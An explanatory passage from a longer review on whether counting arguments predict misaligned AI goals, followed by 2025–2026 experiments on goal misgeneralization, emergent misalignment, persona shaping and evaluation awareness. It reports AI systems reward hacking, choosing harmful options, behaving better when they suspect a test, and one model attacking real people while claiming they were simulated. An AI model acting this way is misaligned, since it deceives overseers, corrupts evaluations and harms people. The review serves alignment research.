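| Claim about numbers | Most of them would lead to scheming | Very few of them are acceptable |
| Claim about training | Training cannot tell them apart, since all score well | Nothing in training steers strongly into the target |
| Conclusion | Training will probably produce a schemer | Training will probably produce an unacceptable goal |

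The difference matters because training rules out most goals. In the earlier example, 10 of a million goals are acceptable. If only 200 goals, including those 10, would score well in training, and training is equally likely to produce any of the 200, the chance of an acceptable goal is 5%. Adding 999 million goals that would all score badly reduces the target's share of goal space from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 million, but the chance of an acceptable goal stays at 5%.

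If AIs might scheme, the chance of an acceptable goal again depends on how many goals are possible. If a tenth of the original million goals would lead an AI to scheme, about 100,000 more goals score well, and the chance of an acceptable one falls to about 1 in 10,000. With a billion possible goals and the same fraction, the chance falls to about 1 in 10 million.

In the later comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, one defender of counting goes further, arguing that every goal is compatible with good performance in training because a capable enough AI would scheme to achieve any of them. If so, the counting and small-target arguments compare nearly the same goals. But the defender concedes that the coin-seeking agent in the video-game experiment was far from capable of such scheming, and that scheming may not describe leading language models well. The defender also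 accepts that counting is negligible evidence if there are other reasons to rule scheming out.

Another participant suggested leaving human values out of the discussion. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares ask why an AI would pursue anything except what its developers trained it to pursue, and answer that there are many ways to perform well in training. The participant noted that the question does not mention "human values". The answer applies to any goal that developers might train for, even one as simple as collecting coins, so it does not depend on the complexity and fragility of human values. A proponent who uses it to support premise 3 therefore has to accept evidence from simple tasks, where trained networks often do what their developers intended.

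### Three answers to one question about a circle

Belrose and Pope cite Bertrand's paradox against the principle of indifference. The paradox involves a circle and an equilateral triangle inside it whose corners touch the circle. The problem is to find how likely a random chord, a straight line from one point on the circle to another, is to be longer than a side of the triangle. If the circle's radius is 1, the chord is longer whenever it passes within 1/2 of the centre. There are at least three ways to draw a chord at random.

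- Pick two points on the circle and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner lies on the first point. The chord is longer than a side if the second point falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. The probability is 1/3.
- Pick a radius, then a point on it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. Half the points on the radius are close enough to the centre, so the probability is 1/2.
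- Pick a point anywhere inside the circle and draw the chord that has it as its midpoint. The point has to fall inside a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

Each method spreads probability evenly over something different. None is more correct than the others until we know how the person draws the chord.

The same thing happens with goals. Suppose an AI will run a village of ten people, and each of its possible goals is to protect some, all or none of them and disregard the rest. There are 2^10 = 1,024 such goals, and people would accept only the goal of protecting all ten. If we describe a goal person by person, with even odds that the AI protects each villager, the acceptable goal has a probability of 1 in 1,024. If we describe it by how many people the AI protects, from none to ten, and treat those 11 numbers as equally likely, the probability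 is 1 in 11. If we instead assign a probability of one half to the AI treating everyone alike, and divide that half equally between protecting everyone and protecting no one, the probability is 1 in 4.

All three descriptions are natural and cover exactly the same goals. Which one gives realistic odds depends on how the AI acquired its attitudes. The first is more plausible if the AI learned about each villager from separate evidence, and the last is more plausible if it learned a single attitude towards people in general. The May 2026 LessWrong post on the paradox compares this to choosing a map projection. On a Mercator map, Greenland looks almost as large as Africa, which is about fourteen times its size.

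The principle of indifference therefore fails for the small-target argument too, so the argument's proponents need a reason to think that training follows their description of goals.

### Are acceptable goals rare under almost any description?

A proponent can reply that the village example makes acceptable goals look too common, because all its goals are about people. Suppose the AI might also have one of 999 rival ambitions, such as making paperclips, and people could accept only an AI with none of them. If all 1,000 options are equally likely, the three shares drop to about 1 in a million, 1 in 11,000 and 1 in 4,000. The shares still differ, but all are small.

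A commenter on the May 2026 post made this reply in general terms, writing that almost none of the many ways to spread uncertainty over possible minds give a large share to minds that value human happiness. The post's author answered that this is a counting argument about counting arguments. Saying "almost none" requires a measure over the ways to spread uncertainty, and that measure has the same problem. In the village, for example, one could first ask whether the AI has any rival ambition, which would give "no rival ambition" a share of a half instead of a thousandth.

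The author is right that the reply doesn't escape the paradox. But the commenter is right that a description which gives acceptable goals a large share needs some justification. The commenter also offered a less arbitrary starting point than a list of goals: every possible setting of the weights in a language model with a quadrillion layers. Some settings would produce a superintelligence, and the commenter thinks a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly. To make friendly ones likely, somebody would have to add a lot of very specific information to the distribution.

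The author thought this a more reasonable prior, but replied that one could say the same about legs. Hardly any of the possible genomes for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, and most would produce little more than a blob of brain. Yet setting up a selection process that reliably produces legs is not very hard. The author thought nobody knows how hard it is to set up one that reliably produces AIs that don't kill people.

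The comparison shows that rarity among possible genomes is a poor guide to what selection produces. But it gives no reason to expect harmless AIs, because legs helped animals survive and reproduce, whereas proponents deny that acceptable goals improve an AI's score. Still, the commenter's condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because developers add a great deal of specific information about people when they train a model on trillions of tokens of human writing.

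The commenter used numbers made up on the spot to illustrate how little the count may matter. In this example, a random superintelligent network has one chance in 10^9,999 of being friendly, pretraining raises the chance to about 20%, and post-training raises it to perhaps 50%. The commenter agreed that almost all the work is in finding out how training changes the odds.

The author preferred to leave the probability undefined rather than assign even odds to every outcome, perhaps treating it as *Knightian uncertainty*, the kind nobody can attach a number to. The commenter found this hard to accept and proposed a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligence spares humanity and costs one cent if it doesn't. Anyone who takes the bet seems to have a probability in mind, but they only need to give survival more than about one chance in 100 billion, so taking it rules out very little.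 The author admitted to having some implied odds but would be reluctant to bet at close to even odds.

The author also gives counting arguments some weight. The commenter had compared them to the look of a mole. A mole is more worrying if it is growing and has blurred edges, but only a test can settle whether it is cancer. The author agreed, and saw this as a difference from Belrose and Pope.

### Does the comparison with overfitting carry over?

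*IABIED Book Review*, a January 2026 review of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, says that a randomly selected goal is as unlikely to suit humans as shuffled metal parts are to form a Boeing 747. According to Gyges, creationists use nearly the same image, a tornado assembling a 747, to argue against evolution. The review also compares the book's confidence to that of a lottery player who knows nothing about the winning number but can still be almost sure of losing. This reasoning is sound for lotteries because their organizers make every ticket equally likely to win.

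Belrose and Pope's parody works at least as well against the small-target argument in this bare form. Functions that add correctly make up a far smaller share of function space than one ticket does of any lottery, yet training finds good approximations to them. A critic in the comments asked why the argument doesn't rule out image classifiers, speech synthesis and every other success of deep learning. The critic's best example was that AI assistants can follow instructions in other languages even when developers gave them examples only in English.

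The parody also weakens premise 3 if the only support for that premise is that there are many ways to perform well in training. There were also many ways to perform well on 992 addition problems, and training did not pick one at random. A proponent has to explain why learning goals is different from learning addition. One explanation, as with scheming, is that an AI with the wrong goal might pass every test that developers can give it.

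Yudkowsky and Soares also offer evidence that doesn't depend on counting. Evolution "trained" humans to reproduce, but most people don't want as many children as possible, and they don't line up to donate to sperm and egg banks. In an online poll, Yudkowsky and Soares offered an imaginary deal. For one dollar, a million children around the world would each be born with one of the buyer's chromosomes, the genetic equivalent of about 21,739 children. Of more than 1,500 respondents, 48.9% said no. At a price of $10,000, only 30% said yes.

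They advise readers not to take the poll too seriously, since Yudkowsky's followers on Twitter are not a representative sample. The broader comparison rests on a real case of a selection process that produced the right behaviour in one environment and not in another. It would be just as strong if goal space were small. But a single case can't show how often such failures happen, or whether gradient descent resembles evolution in the ways that matter.

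The comparison with overfitting shows that a small target doesn't imply a likely miss, but it doesn't refute every argument for expecting one. One of the LessWrong critics illustrated this with an invalid argument whose premises and conclusion are all true: all squares are quadrilaterals, all rectangles are quadrilaterals, therefore all squares are rectangles.

### A target without a goal slot

Belrose and Pope's other objection is that an AI may have no goal separate from the rest of its behaviour. This is a stronger objection to the argument for scheming, because if no separate goal explains an AI's behaviour, there is nothing to count. But an AI can do unacceptable things without a separate goal, as in their own example of the hospital planner that never lets anyone operate.

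If Anyone Builds It contains a version of the small-target argument that does not assume a goal slot. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI's friendly behaviour as the balancing point of many mechanisms that push in different directions. A smarter AI, or one with more control over its surroundings, could settle at another point, much as modern humans eat very different food from their ancestors. The target would be the sets of mechanisms that stay acceptable as conditions change. This version avoids the objection, but nobody has a measure over sets of mechanisms, so the claim that the target is "a tiny fraction" of them is a guess.

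Huemer's rule, that indifference applies only to what is most fundamental, doesn't save the argument either. Even if an AI had a goal slot, its training data and starting parameters would explain which goal was in it. Under Huemer's rule, indifference would therefore apply to the starting parameters, which engineers do draw at random, rather than to goals. Finding out which goals those draws lead to requires studying training.

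Some readers thought that Belrose and Pope's argument proved too much. In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, one observed that some people seem to have internal goals, and that certain changes to a person's brain would make them coherently pursue different ones. Another responded to the claim that evolution only had to produce creatures that behave the right way in situations they were likely to meet, pointing out that fertility had fallen to 0.78 children per woman in Korea and 1.0 in China. Whether or not reproduction was ever anyone's goal, people's behaviour served it less well when their circumstances changed. A critic who talks only about behaviour still has to explain how an AI will behave in circumstances its training did not cover.

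### The version in bits

Proponents who count bits, as Hubinger does, can replace the uniform prior over goals with one that depends on the length of a goal's description:

p(g) ∝ 2^(−K(g))

Here K(g) is the number of bits in the shortest description of the goal g. A goal that takes 20 bits is 1,024 times as likely as one that takes 30.

This improves on the uniform prior. The probabilities can add up to 1 even if there are infinitely many goals, and the overfitting parody doesn't apply, just as it didn't apply to Hubinger's example of fitting a line. The choice of description also matters less than it did in the village example. Translating every goal into another programming language lengthens each description by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translation program. But that number can be large. If a new language changes the difference in length between two goals' descriptions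 by 30 bits, it changes the odds between the goals by a factor of about a billion.

Participants in the forum discussion disagreed about whether this is still the principle of indifference. One said that a preference for short programs builds in substantive assumptions about what is likely. Another replied that the preference follows from the standard derivation, in which a machine reads its program from a tape where every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A particular 10-bit program then comes up once in 1,024 attempts, and a particular 20-bit program about once in a million. The derivation is correct, but it moves the substantive assumption into the choice of machine and tape, which is like the choice of how to draw a chord. It also doesn't describe how companies make AIs, since none of them do it by feeding random bits to a machine.

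A prior that favours simple goals is not necessarily good for humans. One defender remarked that the simplest possible goal, perhaps something like "blackness", would be disastrous. But once goals have different weights, it is less clear what counting them adds. A sceptical reader gave the example of a coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, yet one can be confident that the true value is close to 60% heads. A defender replied that one can simply multiply the number of goals by their probabilities, and that acceptable goals remain rare under every reasonable measure. Multiplying in this way is valid, but the estimate for the coin is good because of the 1,000 tosses, and training data could similarly narrow down an AI's goal.

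Gyges uses the prior in bits against the proponents. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, all optimization methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Mathematicians later proved that this doesn't hold if simple problems are more likely than complex ones. Their result is a good answer to the claim that a vast space makes learning hopeless, but it doesn't show that acceptable goals are among the simple ones.

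The version in bits also needs assumptions that a simple count does not. A commenter who thought Belrose and Pope had attacked a straw man still listed three: the AI must have a fixed model of the world, it must have a slot for a goal that refers to things in that model, and whoever makes the argument must guess how the model represents those things. The first assumption is doubtful for a network that forms its concepts and motives during the same training. The second brings back the objection about separable goals, which the version based on balancing mechanisms had avoided.

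"Simplicity" is hard to define. Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, finds that discussions are often vague about what the word means and how gradient descent selects for it. Hubinger measures it by the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm that a network's weights implement. Belrose and Pope point out that a short description implies a high probability only in a language that gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses. In such a language, "simple" just means "likely", and one can't judge by intuition which goals are simple.

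Proponents have made the same argument about plans. One claimed that a plan picked at random from those that would achieve an ambitious technological feat, with shorter plans more likely to be picked, would very probably kill everyone if carried out. A critic asked why plan length in a formal language should describe what gradient descent favours. A defender answered that the argument holds as long as an AI's biases differ from those of humans. The critic replied that people's biases differ too, and that even split-brain patients, whose brains work quite differently, don't end up with wildly alien values. This fairly answers the claim that any difference is enough, but it leaves open how large the difference between humans and AIs is.

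### How much selection the target requires

After these objections, the small-target argument can still be used to estimate how much selection is needed, but not to predict whether training will supply it. For a target whose starting share is *s*, the amount needed is log₂(1/*s*) halvings.

| Starting point | Target's share | Halvings needed |
|---|---|---|
| Village, one attitude towards everyone | 1 in 4 | 2 |
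| Village, number of people protected | 1 in 11 | about 3.5 |
| Village, person by person | 1 in 1,024 | 10 |
| The commenter's random superintelligent network | 1 in 10^9,999 | about 33,000 |
| One mind among all those that take a million bits | 1 in 2^1,000,000 | 1 million |
| Pythia 31M among random parameter settings | about 1 in 10^(360 million) | about 1.2 billion |

In these units, Bertrand's paradox looks less damaging to the small-target argument. The shares in the village differ by a factor of up to 256, which is only eight halvings. A gap of a million halvings is also clearly not an obstacle in itself. Gyges writes that, for people who believe the counting argument, no amount of empirical understanding could bridge a gap 2^(1,000,000) wide, but ordinary training of a small language model bridged one that took about 1,200 times as many halvings. The comparison is rough because the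 two figures describe different spaces.

Training can keep halving the number of possible goals only if different goals lead to different scores. In the village, ten tests that each put a different villager in danger would single out the goal of protecting everyone. If every test involved the same villager, even a million of them would halve the number of goals only once, leaving 512. An AI that protected people only while being tested would also pass all ten of the varied tests.

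## 2025 and 2026: experiments on where trained models' goals land

An AI that protected all ten villagers and one that protected them only during tests would earn the same score, so which one a company ends up with depends on the goal prior. Pope predicted in 2023 that minds trained on human text would cluster near human ones. Nobody can train a leading model thousands of times to check, so researchers have run smaller experiments. They change one part of the training, such as the reward, the fine-tuning examples or the pretraining text, and measure how the finished model's behaviour changes.

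### A coin at the end of the level

One of the earliest of these experiments involved no human text. Langosco and colleagues trained the CoinRun agent mentioned earlier, which learned to run to the coin's usual place in the video game instead of looking for the coin. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar recount in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) that when Langosco's team moved the coin, the agent played as competently as before but pursued the wrong goal. Researchers call this failure *goal misgeneralization*.

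Both goals had earned full reward, so the agent's inductive bias must have determined which one it learned, and it learned the wrong one. Placing the coin at random in about 2% of training episodes corrected this, because the two goals then led to different places in about 2,000 of every 100,000 episodes. But the researchers already knew which two goals to separate. A developer who had never thought of "run to the end" would have had no reason to move the coin.

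Mishra and colleagues built a version for language models. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train ten models from three families on them. In one training setup, the correct answer was always option A. Only correct answers were rewarded, but a model could earn the reward either by solving the problem or by always choosing A. The researchers then tested the models on 135 new problems with the answers in random order.

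Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A about 99% of the time and got 26% of the problems right, about what it would get by guessing. After training with shuffled answers, the same model got 67% right. Some of the models that chose A still reached the right number in their written reasoning. The table shows how often another language model judged that the reasoning supported the correct answer even though the final choice was wrong.

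| Model | Trained with shuffled answers | Trained with A always correct | After further training with shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11.4% | 42.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 5.7% | 65.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.0% | 10.1% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 29.1% | 11.1% |

The larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%.

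The researchers also offered the models a choice between honest work and something harmful. After the biased training, Qwen2.5 1.5B chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when it was option A and in none when it was option B. Someone who tested only the first order would have concluded that the model preferred harm. One question is weak evidence about the model's values in general, but the result shows that the order of the options can distort such tests.

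Nobody wants option A for its own sake, so pretraining on human text did not keep what these models learned close to human motives. This supports the small-target argument, but only modestly, because always choosing A is closer to a habit than to a goal. A model with this habit doesn't try another approach when someone moves the answer.

The habit of choosing A was also harder to correct afterwards than the CoinRun result might suggest. After 200 more training steps with shuffled answers, two of the three Qwen2.5 1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of 50 questions about other school and college subjects. The CoinRun researchers had varied the coin's position during the original training rather than afterwards.

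### From insecure code to a villain

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior far beyond the task in its examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes without warning the user. The models then gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming, and some declared that AIs should enslave humans. This effect is called *emergent misalignment*. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it appears across model families and sizes, even when fine-tuning adjusts the model through a very small add-on.

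*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same insecure code, but presented it as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, which showed that the code alone was not enough to cause it.

One explanation is that fine-tuning works like an inference about the author. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that it is writing as somebody malicious rather than well-meaning. A malicious author would put a security hole in 90% of answers, and a well-meaning one would do so by accident in 5%. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds of malice by 18, so the probability of malice rises to 15% after one such answer, 77% after two and 98% after three. When the insecure code is for a security course, both kinds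 of author would supply it, so the odds don't change. Gradient descent does not actually perform this calculation, but the sketch predicts both the effect and the result of the control.

The 2026 study looked for the relevant belief inside the model. As a language model processes text, it passes a long list of numbers, *h*, from layer to layer. The researchers found a small set of directions in the space of such lists that four unrelated kinds of bad training data had in common, and the directions were there before any fine-tuning. To remove them, one subtracts the part of *h* that lies along each direction *u*:

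h_new = h − (h·u₁)u₁ − … − (h·u_k)u_k

Subtracting the directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned increased misalignment, with larger doses producing more of it, up to 45.4%. Subtracting them from the weight updates made almost no difference (26.6%). Because the researchers could both prevent and produce the behaviour, these results are much better evidence than a correlation would be.

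*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) identified what some of the directions represent. In four models, fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened internal features related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and characters that ignore safety rules, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Strengthening single features by hand made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62% of cases. Weakening them brought misaligned models almost back to normal.

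### What the villain says about the goal prior

Emergent misalignment supports part of Pope's prediction. Models trained to write insecure code came to resemble a recognizable human type, using concepts they had already learned in pretraining. If training moved models through goal space in arbitrary directions, it should have produced side effects that nobody had a word for. The result illustrates the clustering described in the earlier example of a million goals. But human writing is full of villains, so the cluster contains them too, and a few thousand examples were enough to move a model from one part of it to another.

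The evidence for clustering is weaker than it looks, because researchers mostly test for kinds of bad behaviour that people recognize. They ask a model questions about power, gender or money, and another model scores the answers for malice. These tests would usually miss a strange proxy goal. Mishra and colleagues detected the preference for option A only because they had put it there and knew what to count.

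It is also unclear how directly the villain comes from human writing. When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written documents that had activated the bad features, the models did not reliably become misaligned. Fine-tuning on questions and answers generated from the same content did have this effect. Training on text about manipulators seems to matter less than training on answers in a manipulator's voice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* lists two alternatives to the character explanation, one based on the intentions that the data imply and one based on the training process itself. It describes the question as open because researchers have used such different models and set-ups that nobody can test one account against another.

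In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the schedule of a narrow fine-tuning run to look for a solution that fitted the bad examples equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong case of one. They could also predict how badly a fine-tuned model would answer a given question from the internal activity that the question had caused before fine-tuning. Both findings suggest that the starting model largely determines the result of fine-tuning. However, they tried only a few schedules, so they can't rule out other solutions.

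Fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice does more than teach it to play a part, at least in the two model families tested in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026). The paper compares models that became misaligned through this training with models trained to speak as Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician. With equal amounts of training, the misaligned models defended their false claims under challenge 33–49% of the time, compared with 1.7–10% for the Lovelace models. The misaligned models also applied their claims consistently in new contexts two to four times as often.

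To reduce misbehaviour learned from bad training data, developers can dilute that data, add good training afterwards, or tell the model during training that the user requested the bad behaviour. According to the survey of earlier work in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), models trained in these ways behaved well on general tests but still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the original training data.

### Choosing among learned characters

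The *persona selection model*, which Marks and colleagues proposed in 2026, turns these findings into a general account of assistants. As Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues explain in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), it holds that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many speakers, because working out who is writing makes the next word easier to predict. A *persona* is whatever stays the same about a speaker from one document to the next, such as traits, values and style. Post-training then builds the assistant from personas the model has already learned.

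If this is right, one can write the chance of an acceptable goal as a sum over characters:

P(hit) = Σ P(c) × P(acceptable goal | c), taken over every character c

Human data would then narrow the goal prior by limiting which characters are available. Post-training would do the rest by shifting probability among them.

Several studies of models' internals fit this account. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for four character traits appeared in the internal activity of the open model OLMo-3 within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and could still steer its behaviour after post-training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) maps characters by recording a model's internal activity while it plays each of them. In post-trained models, the main direction of variation was how much the characters resembled the assistant. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*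 (2026) cites this result as evidence that models treat some characters as more likely than others.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests whether an assistant can pick up traits from people in fiction. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one human character advises another. In 100 of the stories, the person asking for help insults the adviser, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. No AI appears in any of them. The researchers then had another model hold ordinary conversations with the fine-tuned model about topics such as medicine, coding and home safety, some with an insult halfway through.

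| Stories used for fine-tuning | Harmful advice to polite users | Harmful advice after an insult |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.3% |
| 6,000 harmless | 0% | 0.9% |
| 5,900 harmless, 100 with sabotage | 0% | 16% |

In a second experiment, with the model Kimi-K2.6, the characters gave good advice about spreadsheets while their body language suggested that they disliked the task, though they never said so. After fine-tuning on these stories, the assistant was less likely to choose a spreadsheet task over one that involved comforting somebody. It had picked up the preference from hints and expressed it by choosing between tasks, which no character in the stories did.

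The assistant also copied some characters more than others. When helpful characters in the stories had the odd habit of talking about bees and dismissive ones talked about crows, the assistant tended to talk about bees. When a prompt made the model dismissive, it favoured the habits of dismissive characters. It also copied characters at Yale or Cambridge more than otherwise identical characters at less famous universities.

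This is some of the best evidence that human data shapes what an assistant wants and does, since the researchers controlled what the characters were like. The results are less comforting, because a resentful streak in under 2% of the stories spread to an otherwise helpful assistant and never appeared in conversations with polite users. The researchers also think their findings may conflict with the persona selection model, because the stories contained only humans and the assistant isn't supposed to be one. If anyone can attach an arbitrary habit to a character with a small set of stories, a character may be less of a fixed set of traits than the persona selection model assumes.

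### What pretraining text says about AI

If assistants take after characters that resemble them, stories about AIs should influence them strongly, and much writing about AI describes it going wrong. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They pretrained four language models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only what the text said about AI. For one model, they filtered out most discussion of AI, which removed about 9% of the documents. For two others, they added synthetic documents, such as news articles, lectures and film plots, that showed AIs either misbehaving or behaving well when the stakes were high. These made up about 1% of the data.

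They then asked each model to answer as an AI assistant in 4,174 scenarios with two options, one of which was misaligned but would help an AI gain resources, avoid being shut down or otherwise get its way. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 tested whether the effect carried over to new situations. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option before post-training.

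| Pretraining text | Situations covered by the added documents | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

So 1% of the text was enough to change the rate in new situations from 40% to 6%. Some of the difference remained after post-training. All four models went through the same fine-tuning on conversations and preferences, and the researchers then instructed them to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model trained on the good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, while the ordinary model chose it 34% of the time.

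Guessing at random between two options would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% could mean that it has bad inclinations in nearly half the scenarios or that it has hardly any inclinations at all. Random guessing can't explain the drop to 6%. But the questions measure what a model expects an AI assistant to do, and training on many stories about honest assistants could change that expectation without changing the model's own goals.

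Other results are harder to explain. After post-training, the model that had read about misbehaving AIs did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because post-training can suppress behaviour more easily when a model already represents it clearly. Tice and colleagues also found that their good examples did not protect models from emergent misalignment. They trained each model only once, and their post-training did not include the reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards that leading companies use.

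The main lesson for the dispute over the goal prior is that knowing a model was trained on human text is not enough to tell where the prior is centred. Two models can share 99% of their training data and give very different answers. This experiment supports Pope's argument that the data determine what a model is like. It also means that the prior may be centred on bad goals by default if developers train on unfiltered internet text about AI.

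### The same sentences in a different order

Minder and colleagues tried to give a model its values during pretraining. They wrote a constitution, a set of principles for how an assistant should behave, and used another model to write short first-person reflections on about 10% of the pretraining documents, based on those principles. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the text. They included the reflections throughout pretraining for one model with 3 billion parameters, and included the same reflections only in the final stage for another. Both models then had identical post-training.

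To measure the models' preferences, the researchers used dilemmas in which two values conflict. In one, an AI discovers that a trial of a life-saving drug used fabricated results. It has to choose between reporting this, which favours truthfulness, and keeping the drug available to patients, which favours care. The researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two options, so a model couldn't avoid the question by refusing to answer. They then converted the wins and losses of 16 values into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. For two values with ratings R_A and R_B, the expected share of conflicts that A wins is

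1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 200 points, for instance, means that a value should win about 76% of the time.

The model that had read the reflections from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest. The one that read them at the end put learning and creativity first, as did models that had never read them. Early reflections also led to fewer risky choices than late ones, and the gap grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model to 19 in the larger one. Late reflections were at least as good as early ones at protecting a model from *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to trick it into answering harmful requests.

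The two main models learned from the same tokens but ended up with different priorities. That doesn't fit the Bayesian picture of training from the experiments with small networks, in which the outcome depends on which examples a network has to fit and not on their order. It suggests that the density factor in Scherlis and Belrose's formula can matter for values, although one pair of runs is weak evidence. If it does, a language model's goal prior can't be calculated from volume alone.

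Tice and colleagues reached a different conclusion about timing. In their experiment, good examples in the last 1% of training worked nearly as well as examples throughout. After post-training, the misalignment rate was 15.2% with the late examples and 13.2% with examples throughout. The two studies may disagree because Tice and colleagues tested situations like those in their training documents, whereas the dilemmas that Minder and colleagues used had no counterpart in training. Late training may be enough to teach a model what to do in familiar cases, but less effective at changing which values it puts first.

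All these measurements show how a model ranks written options. A truthfulness rating shows which of two written answers a model assigns the higher probability. It doesn't show that the model would steer toward truthful outcomes over a long task, or find another way if someone blocked its first approach. The gains also depended on post-training. Much of the benefit disappeared when the post-training conversations did not match the persona from pretraining.

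### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning is the part of training where human text has the least influence, because the model learns from the consequences of its own outputs. If reinforcement learning moves a model's goals away from human ones, more of it should strengthen the small-target argument.

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models trained with a flawed reward. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a fault in the scoring, such as passing a programming test without writing a working program. The models learned to do this in training environments that a company really used, and then became misaligned more broadly. Later safety training on ordinary conversations made the models safe on prompts that resembled a chat, but they were still misaligned on tasks where they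 acted as agents.

This is evidence that reinforcement learning can damage a model's values without anyone intending it, but it is not good evidence that the damage leads away from human patterns. A model that learns to cheat at programming and then deceives people about other things has generalized roughly as a cynic would expect a person to. The preference for option A, which also came from reinforcement learning, is a better example of a tendency with no human counterpart. The experiments suggest that a flawed reward can produce either a human vice or a meaningless habit. Nobody has measured which is more common when training is long and varied.

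Some newer results are milder. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) examines versions of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights, after reinforcement learning on a constitution. None showed egregious emergent misalignment. But although the training was meant to instil good principles, the share of answers that a judge rated subtly misaligned rose from 1.0% in the original model to between 15.0% and 40.5%, depending on how the researchers framed the rules. They had altered the scoring of this test, so its percentages aren't comparable with those from other studies. In a separate test that gives models an incentive to blackmail people or let them die, no version blackmailed anyone, and the original and retrained models together took a lethal action in 2 of 1,676 samples.

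### When a model suspects a test

All the evidence so far about models' goals comes from their behaviour, which is a weaker guide when a model knows that someone is watching. Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before their release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), those tests indicate that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI are weakening.

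Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test and misbehaves 5% of the time when it doesn't. If it never suspected a test, 1,000 tests would almost certainly reveal the misbehavior. If it suspects a test in 96% of cases, only 40 of the 1,000 tests are informative, so passing all 1,000 is little better evidence of good behavior than passing those 40. The chance that the model does so is 0.95^40, or about 13%.

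A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses an audit in which the AI company Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts for its model Claude Mythos 5.2, the readings linked awareness of a test to a specific choice, compared with 32–36% for three other recent Anthropic models. Cheema objects that Anthropic did not say how this awareness changed the choices, or by how much, so we can't tell from the 43% figure whether the model looks better in tests than it is.

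In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The results come from a couple of days' work, and peralice describes them as very tentative. They suggest that a newer model's lower rate of cheating may partly reflect a better sense of what the tester is looking for.

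In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. A model that guesses wrongly about what the testers want can therefore seem less safe than it is. These tests still don't show what goals a model would have if it had no tester to consider.

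A model's belief that it is in a simulation can also be a poor excuse for harmful behaviour. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). In its written reasoning, the model often claimed, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar behaviour in other companies' models and advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

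## 2025 and 2026: whether goals near human concepts are near enough

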